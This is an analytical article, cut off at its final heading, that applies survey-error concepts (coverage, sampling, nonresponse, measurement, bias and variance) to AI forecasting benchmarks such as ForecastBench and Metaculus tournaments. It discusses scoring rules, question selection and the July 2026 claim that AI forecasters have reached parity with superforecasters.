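# What AI forecasting benchmarks can learn from survey error frameworks

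## Survey error and how it applies to a forecasting test

A forecasting benchmark tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system predicts real events. Its organisers collect questions about things that have not happened yet, ask the system for a probability on each, wait for the outcomes and compute a score. Most benchmarks also put some of the questions to people, or compare the system's forecasts with prices on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. Examples include ForecastBench, a running ranking of AI models and human forecasters, and FutureEval, a contest between bots and professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Claims that AI now forecasts as well as skilled humans are usually based on tests of this kind.

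The result of a forecasting test is an estimate. The organisers observe some forecasters on some questions, asked in one way, and readers apply the result to many other questions and people. Survey researchers face the same problem when they use a thousand interviews to describe a country. Since the 1940s they have developed a list of the ways a published figure can differ from the truth, and they call the whole difference total survey error. The list applies easily to forecasting tests, though a few entries need some thought.

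### Questions, probabilities and scores

A forecasting question must be worded precisely enough for somebody to decide later how it turned out. For example, Metaculus asked in its spring 2026 tournament, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Each forecaster answers with a probability. When the date arrives, the organisers resolve the question by applying rules they wrote in advance and declaring the outcome. This question resolved Yes. Sometimes the rules don't settle the outcome or the question turns out to be flawed, and the organisers annul it. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in that tournament.

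The most common score is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. A bot that gave the Anthropic question 70% would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, because the question resolved Yes. If it had resolved No, the bot would have scored 0.49. Organisers average the scores over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

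A little algebra shows what the average contains. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The left-hand term reflects how uncertain the event is, and forecasters can't reduce it. The right-hand term is the forecaster's own error, and it falls to zero only when *p* equals *q*. Honest forecasts therefore get the best expected score, which is why statisticians call the Brier score "proper". The right-hand term also helps readers interpret Brier scores, since missing the true chance by ten percentage points on every question adds 0.01 to the expected score.

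Some plausible scores reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster estimating the chance that a fair die shows a six. If the score were simply the probability given to whatever happened, the honest answer of 17% would earn 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80. Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithm of that probability, which removes the incentive to be dishonest.

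Its head-to-head score compares two forecasters on one question, and equals 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. When bots are compared with professionals, zero means a tie and a positive score favours the bots. Another question in the spring tournament offered four ranges for March 2026's rank among the warmest Marches on record, and the correct range was second or third. If the bots had put 40% on that range and the professionals 50%, the bots' score would have been 100 × ln(0.40/0.50), or about −22. If the bots had put 2% on it and the professionals 20%, the score would have been −230, enough to lower the average over 99 questions by 2.3 points. Metaculus keeps probabilities on yes-or-no questions between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the bots can lose at most 691 points on any one of them.

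The two scores can disagree about who forecast better. Suppose 97 of 100 questions resolve Yes, and forecaster A gives every question a 99.9% chance of Yes while forecaster B gives every question 90%. A has the better average Brier score, 0.030 against B's 0.034. But A's average head-to-head score against B is −3.7, so B wins on that measure, because the logarithm penalizes A's three confident misses more than it rewards A's slightly better forecasts on the other 97 questions. Neither score is wrong, but they penalize confident mistakes differently, so a claim that AI beats humans can hold under one and fail under the other.

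### Total survey error

The standard account of the survey framework is Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg's review *Total survey error* (2010). Probability theory guarantees unbiased estimates when researchers draw people at random from a complete list and everybody answers truthfully. The review traces the framework to the worry that real fieldwork meets none of those conditions. The framework sorts the resulting errors into problems of measurement and problems of representation. The sociologist Matthew Salganik illustrates both in *The total survey error framework*, a section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, with a survey of attitudes to online privacy among adults in France. The researcher has to infer the respondents' attitudes from their answers, which is measurement, and the attitudes of all French adults from those of the respondents, which is representation. A survey can do one of these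 well and still get the other wrong.

Representation error has four parts. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the framework to social media data and gives the usual definitions, which go back to a textbook by Groves and co-authors.

Coverage error comes from the frame, the list from which researchers draw their sample. A telephone list leaves out people without telephones and includes some business numbers. This error exists before anyone draws a sample, so a larger sample from the same list does not reduce it. Sampling error is the difference between the people researchers happen to draw and the list as a whole. Researchers introduce it deliberately, because interviewing everybody costs too much.

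Nonresponse error arises when the people who do not answer differ from those who do. *Overview of surveys*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes refusing the whole survey (unit nonresponse) from skipping a particular question (item nonresponse). Adjustment error comes last. Researchers who know their sample has too few young men give more weight to the ones they have, and those weights can be wrong.

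The measurement side has three kinds of error. Poor validity means the questions don't fully capture the thing of interest, such as political leaning. Measurement error in the narrow sense is the gap between a respondent's true answer and the answer they give, caused by a failing memory, a wish to look good or the wording of the question. Processing error happens afterwards, when someone codes a written answer into the wrong category or cleans the data badly.

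Every one of these errors can take either of two forms. Salganik's way of explaining them is to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth is the bias. The scatter of the estimates around their own average is the variance. The usual summary of both is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Its square root, the root mean squared error, is in the same units as the estimate and gives the typical size of a miss. The formula explains why a slightly biased method can beat an unbiased one. If the unbiased method scatters widely enough, its typical miss is larger. (The Brier score is also an average of squared errors, but those are the forecaster's errors about the world. Here the errors are the test's, about the forecaster.)

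Survey organisations seldom compute the mean squared error of their own surveys. Hansen, Benson and colleagues (2016), in guidelines that the University of Michigan hosts for cross-national surveys, give three reasons. The calculation differs for every question and statistic in a survey. The true value is usually unknown, so researchers substitute an estimate from a better survey, which has errors too. The sources of error also mix, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the error. Groves and Lyberg add that the designs needed to estimate each component of error are burdensome. They see the framework's lasting value in planning surveys, where it helps balance costs against errors.

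A claim such as "this model forecasts better than experts" is about the model's average advantage over every question the claim covers. The outcomes of individual questions eventually become known, but no register records that average.

### The components in a forecasting test

Researchers have already adapted the framework for uses beyond surveys. Sen and colleagues applied it to social media data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a version called TS2E for survey respondents simulated by language models, and Total Evaluation Error extends the idea to AI evaluations. Nobody appears to have published a mapping of the whole framework onto forecasting benchmarks. The right-hand column of the table therefore argues by analogy from the survey definitions, and no source has tested it as a whole.

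| Component | Example in a survey | Counterpart in a forecasting test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The telephone list omits people without telephones | The source of questions omits topics or time spans that the claim is about, or the pool of humans omits the kind of expert that the claim names |
| Sampling | One random thousand adults and not another | These questions and these forecasters, and not others |
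| Nonresponse | Supporters of the trailing candidate decline to take part | Forecasters skip the questions they find hard, or a bot crashes and submits nothing |
| Adjustment | Weights for age and sex push the estimate the wrong way | A correction for question difficulty favours forecasters who answered a particular mix |
| Validity | A scale for political leaning picks up interest in politics | The score picks up something other than foresight, such as access to a market price |
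| Measurement | The order of the questions changes the answers | News from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster |
| Processing | A clerk puts a written answer in the wrong category | Software misreads the probability, or the organisers resolve the question wrongly |

Validity and measurement are hard to separate in a forecasting test, because there is no interview and no private true answer for a respondent to conceal. "Measurement error" is therefore a convenient term for the whole gap between forecasting ability and what the test records.

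Benchmark organisers can easily confuse coverage error with sampling error. A benchmark that uses every open question on a platform is a census of that platform, so it has no sampling error with respect to it. But the census does not reduce the coverage error in a claim about forecasting in general. Sen and colleagues make the same point about social media, where a researcher can often collect everything on a platform and still not know how its users differ from the public.

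Errors that the two sides do not share distort a comparison between human and AI forecasters. Hansen and colleagues call this problem "comparison error" when it arises between countries whose national surveys have different flaws. In a forecasting test, a badly written question affects both sides, so much of the error cancels when the organisers subtract one score from the other, and the comparison can be sound even though both scores are flawed. If news from after the forecast date reaches only the model, the error does not cancel, and the comparison is unsound even if the human scores are accurate.

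Survey researchers have disagreed about what counts as error. *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective* (Smith, 2011) argues that "total survey error" should cover only differences between a true and a measured value, and that anyone who includes other variation should call it "total survey measurement variation." Forecasting needs the same distinction, because two benchmarks can give opposite results for the same model without either being in error, if one has questions about elections next month and the other about interest rates next year. Until someone specifies which questions a claim about the model covers, there is no true value to compare a benchmark's result with.

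### Two samples at once

A poll has one sample, made up of people, but a test of humans against AI has two, because the organisers choose both the questions and the humans who answer them. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared bots with a sample of 10 professional forecasters on a sample of 99 questions.

The small number of forecasters matters for the claim that professional forecasters do better than these bots, because another ten professionals would have produced a different result. It doesn't matter for the narrower claim that this team of ten did better than these bots, because the team is fixed and only the questions could have been different.

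Suppose, hypothetically, that forecasters' long-run Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and that a benchmark averages the scores of ten forecasters. Sampling those ten contributes a standard error of 0.02/√10, or about 0.006. If the gap between the human and AI scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, sampling 500 questions contributes another 0.15/√500, or about 0.007. The combined standard error is about 0.009, ignoring the possibility that some forecasters do better on particular questions. With 5,000 questions, the error from sampling questions falls to 0.002, but the error from sampling forecasters stays at 0.006, so the total is still nearly 0.007. Reducing it much further would require more forecasters. A confidence interval based only on variation between questions omits the error from sampling forecasters.

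The sample of AI systems also depends on the claim. A claim about one named model involves no sampling of systems, apart from the variation between repeated runs. A claim about "AI" or "the best bots" does involve sampling, and the sample is usually the winners from a leaderboard. Some of those winners were lucky, and if the organisers measure them on the same questions that made them winners, their luck counts as skill.

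### What surveyors have measured

Survey error frameworks matter because the errors outside the usual margin can be large. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a series on a statistics blog, points out that a poll's margin of error holds only if there is no coverage, nonresponse or measurement error. Elections offer a rare chance to see how far polls miss when these errors are present, because the vote count supplies a true value.

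*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared the two-party split in 4,221 polls with the election results. The polls came from the final three weeks of 608 US state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. Their root mean squared error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the reported margins implied. Pollsters normally calculate the margin as if they had a simple random sample, which gives about ±3.5 points for 800 respondents. That margin is about two standard errors, so sampling error alone would give a root mean squared error of less than 2 points.

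| Race | Typical miss expected from random sampling | Typical miss observed | Share of 95% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 points | 3.9 points | 74% |
| President (state level) | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 88% |

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues then used a statistical model to split the error into a bias shared by all polls of a race and random scatter, which can exceed what sampling alone would produce. The shared bias averaged about 2 points in absolute size. Over all races and years the errors centred on zero, favouring neither party, but polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction. This is probably because pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Averaging more polls of the same race cannot remove this shared bias.

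The factor of two does not hold for all surveys. In the presidential races the excess was only about a quarter. Small, careful probability samples tend to have less total error than very large volunteer samples, even though their stated margins are wider. Polls can also miss because opinion changes between the interview and the vote. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues limited this problem by using polls from the last three weeks, when the average error was stable. However, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between poll and election, so the exact split between bias and scatter is less certain than the overall error.

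Like a pollster's margin of error, a leaderboard's confidence interval is too narrow if it is computed only from the variation between questions. It is unclear how much wider it should be, because forecasting skill has no equivalent of an election result to check estimates against, and the correction factor for polls may not apply. Shared bias is the more useful lesson from polling. Two benchmarks that take their questions from the same platforms will tend to err in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

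Economists have measured the components of survey error separately. Meyer and Mittag (2019), in *An Empirical Total Survey Error Decomposition Using Data Combination*, linked three major household surveys to records of every payment that two large government benefit programmes made in New York State. They could then see whether each household had been missed by the survey, had skipped the question, or had answered incorrectly. Total error was large and its make-up varied, but wrong answers were always by far the biggest part.

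In *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They matched 18 measures of income and benefit receipt from the survey behind the official US poverty statistics to administrative records over more than two decades. For nearly half of the measures, the bias exceeded 40%. The main source of bias was people not reporting benefits they had received. They conclude that more accurate reporting would bring larger gains than more responses, although survey organisations have traditionally worried most about falling response rates.

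Two details of that study bear on forecasting tests. When a respondent skips a question, the survey office fills the gap with a value from someone who answered, so the underreporting spreads into the filled-in values. A benchmark that replaces a missing forecast with one derived from other forecasters would inherit their errors. The study also found that absolute error, which adds up misses in both directions, tended to rise over the years even where the net bias stayed stable, so a stable average can hide worsening records.

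These economists' method carries over to forecasting, but their finding that measurement error dominates may not. People forget that they received benefits or prefer to hide it, and neither problem applies to a probability that a bot submits. The economists found the largest error, in a place where their field had not mainly been looking, because they had an outside record to check against.

### Why more questions do not cure a biased set

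The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave the general relation between the size of a dataset and its quality. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a finite population in which each member has some value, and in which a dataset records a share *f* of the members. The error of the dataset's average, meaning its distance from the population's average, is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

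Here σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a member's value and whether the dataset records that member.

The derivation starts by marking each member 1 if the dataset records it and 0 if it does not. The error is then the covariance between the marks and the values, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks, which average *f*, is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula. It requires no assumption about how the data came about, since it only rewrites the error.

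The error in an average grows with how much the values vary (σ), how much of the population the dataset misses (the square root), and how strongly inclusion in the dataset correlates with the value itself (ρ). Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, which is why a small random sample works. Without random selection, even a tiny ρ can cause a large error. Meng estimated ρ from a large 2016 US election survey. For whether people said they would vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005, which most researchers would round to zero. With that ρ, a survey of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have an error of 0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of the same size.

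In a benchmark, the population is all the questions a claim covers, and each question's value is the difference between the AI's Brier score and the humans' score. Then ρ measures whether questions on which the AI does relatively well are more likely to be included in the benchmark. Many ordinary choices could produce such a correlation, such as preferring questions that resolve quickly or that a data feed can settle. The same formula works for people, with forecasters as the population and their skill as the value. A correlation would arise there if keen and able forecasters were more likely to volunteer.

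The error also depends on how broad the claim is. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, σ is 0.15 and ρ is 0.005. If the claim covers 5,000 questions, the error is about 0.002. If it covers 500,000, the error is about 0.024, or about ten times as large. In practice, ρ would also change as the claim widened, but there is little reason to expect it to shrink in proportion.

Meng's formula holds only if the recorded values are correct, as Meng says, so it covers representation error but not the error that arises when a model has already seen the answers. It also applies only to a population that someone could in principle list, and "questions about the future" doesn't qualify until someone defines which questions it includes.

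Suppose that the paired differences between AI and human Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the way questions are chosen biases the average difference by 0.010 in the AI's favour. That bias is as large as the average loss a forecaster takes from missing the true chance by ten percentage points on every question. Even slight selection can cause it. If the benchmark records 1% of the questions that the claim covers, a ρ of 0.007 in size is enough. If the organisers then add questions from the same source, the standard error falls but the bias stays the same.

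| Questions | Standard error | Root mean squared error | How often a 95% interval contains the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.010 | less than 1% |

Going from 500 questions to 5,000 cuts the standard error by two thirds, but it only reduces the typical miss from 0.012 to 0.010 because the bias remains. The confidence interval also narrows around the wrong number, so it contains the truth nine times in ten with 100 questions but almost never with 5,000. Above 225 questions, the bias is larger than the standard error, and improving the question source helps more than adding questions. Halving the bias with 500 questions would give a typical miss of 0.008, compared with 0.010 for 5,000 questions with the original bias.

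## The questions ForecastBench asks, and the ones it leaves out

ForecastBench's organisers publish where its questions come from, which makes it a good place to look for coverage error. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and releases a new round of 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round combines 250 "market questions" from four forecasting platforms with 250 "dataset questions", which the institute's software generates by filling in templates from five data sources. The round of 28 September 2025 included the market question "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" One dataset question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later.

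Forecasters give one probability for each market question. For a dataset question they give up to eight, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead.

The table lists the nine sources. The question counts come from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and are for the question bank from which the institute drew its early rounds. The shares of Yes answers come from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which tests a forecasting agent on past ForecastBench questions. These shares cover 200 questions from two rounds in autumn 2025 for the platforms, and the benchmark's longer history for the data sources.

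| Source | What the questions concern | Questions in the 2024 bank | Share resolving Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Events that users bet on | 915 | 11% |
| Metaculus | Events that users forecast | 722 | 15% |
| Manifold | Events that users bet on | 405 | 18% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Events that users forecast | 18 | 0% |
| ACLED | Protests, riots and battles, by country | 3,220 | 0% or 23%, depending on the template |
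| Yahoo Finance | Whether a share price will be higher | 509 | 58% |
| Wikipedia | Vaccines, chess rankings, swimming records | 428 | 0% to 99%, depending on the template |
| FRED | Whether an economic series will have risen | 166 | 42% |
| DBnomics | Whether a French weather station will be warmer | 52 | 56% |

The overall score gives the dataset and market halves equal weight, however many questions have resolved in each. On the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, the forecasting system Cassi had 1,421 dataset results and 200 market results, so each market result counted about seven times as much as a dataset result.

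The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after an adjustment for question difficulty. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Cassi led the model Grok 4.20 overall, 67.9 to 67.8, because its lead on market questions outweighed its slightly lower score on dataset questions. Grok would have led if dataset questions had carried two thirds of the weight instead of half. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so neither ranking means much.

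### What the pool represents

In survey terms, the nine sources and the rules for drawing from them are the frame. The target population is harder to name. Readers of the leaderboard usually want to know how well AI forecasts in general, or on the things they care about, but nobody has described a population of questions that an even split of platform and template questions would represent.

Karger and colleagues aimed to draw an equal number of questions from each source and to spread them evenly over subjects within the source. They wanted to make the set representative and to stop developers from tuning a model to one type of question. An equal draw serves the second aim better than the first. With 50 questions from each data source, a round would include nearly all of the 52 questions in the DBnomics bank but only about one in 64 of the questions about armed conflict. DBnomics is a database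 of economic statistics, but every ForecastBench question from it is about the temperature in France. Temperatures at the weather stations also move together, with an average correlation of 0.93 according to Murphy, so one cold spell can settle many of these questions.

The institute has practical reasons for its design. Templates and platform feeds let it run the benchmark with little manual work and update the scores every night. It takes only platform questions with active trading, because those tend to be better written. The platforms also supply questions that no data series could, such as whether anybody will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. These are good reasons, but questions that are easy to resolve aren't necessarily typical of the questions people need answered.

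Another benchmark could reasonably choose a very different mix of topics. Murphy had a language model sort 400 ForecastBench questions by topic, and found 76 about financial markets, 69 about sport and entertainment and 66 about geopolitics and conflict. Among 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament in spring 2025, the largest groups were domestic politics (35) and geopolitics (29), and only two questions were about financial markets and two about sport. Forecasting sport badly would therefore hurt a model's score much more on the ForecastBench questions than on the Metaculus ones.

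The time horizon narrows the pool further. A ten-year forecast from 2025 cannot get a final score until 2035. Of the roughly 250 market questions in each of Murphy's two rounds, only about 100 had resolved five months later, and the dataset questions had reached only their 7-, 30- and 90-day resolution dates.

Including only resolved questions can also bias the sample toward one answer. The Mars question could resolve Yes on any day but can't resolve No until its deadline, so a set of questions that closed by 2026 would include it only if the answer was Yes. Karger and colleagues reduced this problem in the original design by scoring each open market question against the platform's latest crowd forecast until the question closed. Murphy kept only resolved questions, but the effect was probably small because only one market question in eight resolved Yes.

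### How much the draw matters

Many ForecastBench questions are nearly settled when the institute asks them. Murphy's 200 dataset questions included 20 on whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within months, 20 on whether conflict in some country would rise tenfold, and ten on whether a chess player's rating would rise by 1%. None of these resolved Yes. Another five were about swimming records, all of which stood. These 55 questions are more than a quarter of the dataset questions, and any sensible forecaster gets them almost exactly right.

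Share prices have the opposite problem. They behave so much like a random walk that Murphy's agent and the other systems in the comparison did about as well on them as a constant 50% forecast.

The market half also has many near-certain questions. Murphy calculated that submitting the platform's price on each of the 200 market questions would give a Brier score of 0.034. If prices are well calibrated, the expected score on a question priced at *p* is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.0475 for any price between 5% and 95%. An average of 0.034 is possible only if at least a quarter of the prices were below 5% or above 95%. The real share was probably much higher, because a question priced at 15% has an expected score of 0.13. With only 200 questions, however, the 0.034 is uncertain.

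Differences in question difficulty are large enough to hide differences between forecasters. Murphy compared 12 configurations on the same 400 questions and found that the question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while the configuration accounted for 2.7%.

Murphy also checked whether those 400 questions were typical by running the agent on all 23,150 forecasts it could have made on resolved questions between March 2025 and April 2026. The agent scored about 72 on the Brier Index for the sample and about 69 for the wider pool. Compared with the wider pool, the sample's market questions were 6.5 points easier and its dataset questions were 1.2 points harder. The overall gap of about three points is larger than the agent's 2.4-point lead over Cassi on the sample.

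Murphy expects the easier draw of questions to have helped the other systems equally. That is reasonable when they all answer the same questions, but it doesn't help when comparing the agent's score of 72 with another system's score on a different draw.

### Keeping only the uncertain questions

Results from simulated worlds suggest that organisers should be careful about dropping near-certain questions in favour of uncertain ones, even though near-certain questions separate forecasters so little. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games up to a chosen turn, gave AI models a written report of the situation and asked them for the probabilities of later events. They then replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point with different random seeds. They took the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability *q* and scored each forecast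 *p* by its excess Brier score, (p − q)², which does not depend on the luck of a single outcome.

One of the games was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. From 23,241 candidate questions, Lee and colleagues chose 750 whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 5% and 95%. All 24 models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The best model had an excess score of 0.103, compared with 0.075 for the constant forecast. For Micropolis, a city simulator, they also set aside the near-certain questions but did not balance the rest, most of which had true probabilities below 25%. On those questions, 23 of the same 24 models beat the constant 50%.

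Some of the contrast comes from the way the questions were picked. Suppose a forecaster knows only that events of a certain kind happen with an average probability of *m*. The forecaster should answer *m* to every question, because no other constant answer has a better expected score. Now suppose the organisers pick questions whose true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. These have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so the forecaster's expected excess score is

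1/12 + (m − 1/2)²

Someone who answers 50% to every question loses only the 1/12, or about 0.083. A forecaster who knows the subject therefore scores worse than one who knows nothing about it, unless *m* is 1/2.

| Average probability before selection (*m*) | Excess score for answering *m* | Excess score for answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 40% | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| 30% | 0.123 | 0.083 |
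| 20% | 0.173 | 0.083 |
| 12% | 0.228 | 0.083 |

The bottom row uses the share of ForecastBench market questions that resolved Yes in Murphy's sample. The forecaster in that row has made no mistake about the world, but didn't know how the organisers drew the questions.

In FreeCiv, the models' forecasts on the 750 questions averaged 31%, while the true probabilities averaged 50%. That gap alone worsened their average score by at least 0.19², or 0.036, which is more than half of their average shortfall against the constant 50%. Selection can't explain the whole gap, and some of it came from the models underestimating probabilities. Their forecasts were only weakly correlated with the true probabilities (0.19), and they also gave low probabilities to a separate set of events that were almost certain to happen.

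Organisers of real benchmarks can't see true probabilities, but they can filter on market prices or drop questions on which all the models agree. Both filters raise the share of surprising outcomes. A forecaster who has learned that most dramatic events don't happen will look worse, and one who moves every answer towards 50% will look better. Over time, developers can learn the filter, and the score will partly measure how well they know it. The two simulations suggest that cutting off the extremes does less damage than evening out what remains, although they differ in other ways too.

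Selecting questions by their outcome is worse still, because a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can then score better by misreporting them. If every event in some class has a 12% chance, and organisers balance their test so that half the answers are Yes, a forecaster who correctly answers 12% gets a worse expected Brier score (0.394) than one who always answers 50% (0.25). When organisers filter on price alone, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities still does best by reporting them.

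ForecastBench's published rules filter questions by trading activity and quality, not by price. This avoids the problem but means keeping many near-certain questions. The benchmark still provides little information about skill at forecasting rare events. In Micropolis, models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events with an average true probability of 1.5%. Forecasting 5% for such an event adds only about 0.001 to the expected Brier score, so a model could overstate rare risks threefold with little effect on its leaderboard rank.

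### What decision makers ask

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* is the most direct objection to the question pool. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI hasn't replaced them. The company argues that dataset questions favour AI because they have long records and clear base rates, and that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data. Some market questions are like this, but others are closer to dataset questions, such as the price of a commodity on a given date. Clients also tend to want a range of outcomes with reasons, and help deciding what to ask.

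Good Judgment adds that the templates are now public, so developers can prepare for them. Murphy's results support this. A table of past Yes rates for each template, with no AI, got a Brier Index of 58.3 on the dataset questions, against 59.6 for Cassi and 62.7 for Murphy's agent. On the temperature questions, the agent bypassed its language model and counted how often past years had been warmer at the same time of year. Counting past years is a sensible way to forecast the weather, but it has little to do with the judgement that a government or company pays for.

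Good Judgment offers less convincing evidence that superforecasters have a bigger advantage on market questions than on dataset questions. It cites their market score of 80.3 on the April leaderboard, against 75.8 for Cassi, and notes that Cassi's Brier score was about 50% larger. On dataset questions the scores were 63.9 and 61.5. Converted back to Brier scores, the human lead was nearly the same on both types, at about 0.020 on market questions and 0.018 on dataset questions. The percentage gap is larger on market questions mainly because those questions are more predictable and both Brier scores are small.

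The objection matters for claims that AI can replace paid forecasters. Good Judgment gives plausible reasons why AI would do relatively worse on clients' questions than on those in the pool, but it provides no scores on client questions. The size of the coverage error is therefore unknown.

The institute lists the yes/no format as a limitation. The format excludes questions with several possible answers and questions that ask for a range, such as the 95th percentile of next week's change in a share price. The institute planned to add quantile questions and new dataset questions in autumn 2026, but all the ForecastBench scores above come from yes/no questions.

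There is some evidence that the format hides a weakness. Lee and colleagues asked models for percentiles of future quantities in FreeCiv. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but they exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time at one of the longer horizons. For historical measles cases in US states, the figure was 82% for forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

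Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals top humans on traditional questions and asks whether it does as well on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Policy makers need these forecasts, but platforms rarely offer them because they have to refund the bets if the condition isn't met. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters.

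In ForecastBench's original design, half of the 1,000 questions in a round were pairs, and models had to give a probability for every combination of the two answers. The pairs were close to conditional questions, because these probabilities determine the chance that one event happens if the other does. The institute did not ask its human forecasters about the pairs because experts' time was expensive, so the pairs could not be used to compare models with people. The later account of the 500-question round does not mention them.

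Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test in FreeCiv. They told models one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked the same question again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction at least 86% of the time. Their scores still didn't improve on average, because they moved by the wrong amount. Most of the error was there before the models were told the new fact. A forecaster who knew the original probability but ignored the fact would have had an excess score of 0.015, compared with the models' average of 0.119.

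Conditional forecasts can also mislead even when they are accurate. A bad economy might cause the Democrats to win and then continue after the election, so a forecaster could correctly expect a weak economy if they win, even if their victory did nothing to cause it. The causal question is what would happen if only the winner changed. No platform can resolve it, because we only observe what happens under the actual winner. In a simulation, researchers can load the same saved game twice and change one thing. Lee and colleagues did this with a simulated epidemic, vaccinating part of the population in one set of replays. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. However, when nobody was vaccinated, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the numbers in the report.

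Alexander's list of gaps also includes AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. Alexander notes that some experts deny that AI progress is especially hard to forecast. If it is, a high score on questions about share prices, sport and French weather is poor evidence that a forecaster can predict it.

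## ForecastBench's human baseline and the July 2026 claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a documented record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared current AI systems with forecasts that people had made in July 2024. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December, so the leaderboard's human scores still come from a single survey.

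### The 2024 survey

Karger and colleagues put 200 of the 1,000 questions in that round to two groups of people. One group was 500 members of the public, whom they recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In a one-hour survey, each person gave a probability and reasons for 20 random questions from the 200. The other group was 39 superforecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions. They had nine days and also began with 20 random questions each.

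Each group's forecast on a question was its median answer. This is a demanding standard for a single AI system, because a crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than any particular member's, as a reader of Bastani and colleagues pointed out.

The superforecasters clearly won. The table gives Brier scores on 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts, and the overall score weights the two types equally.

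| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI model, shown the market price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Best AI model, not shown the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Both AI rows are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024.

The public gave at least 40 forecasts per question and 49 on average, while the superforecasters gave eight on average and sometimes only three. The 20 questions assigned to each of the 39 superforecasters would have produced only about four forecasts per question. The other half came from superforecasters who answered more than their assigned 20, as the organisers allowed. People tend to pick questions they know something about, which probably helped the median, whereas the AI systems had to answer every question.

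Accounts differ on how much the superforecasters conferred. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, describes them as "working largely alone, with minimal updating". Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, starting about halfway through the nine-day survey, in which the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. "Working largely alone" therefore fits the first half of the survey but not the design of the second, although it is unclear how much the forecasters used the chance to talk. Good Judgment is right that updating was limited, since nobody could revise a forecast after the due date.

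### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

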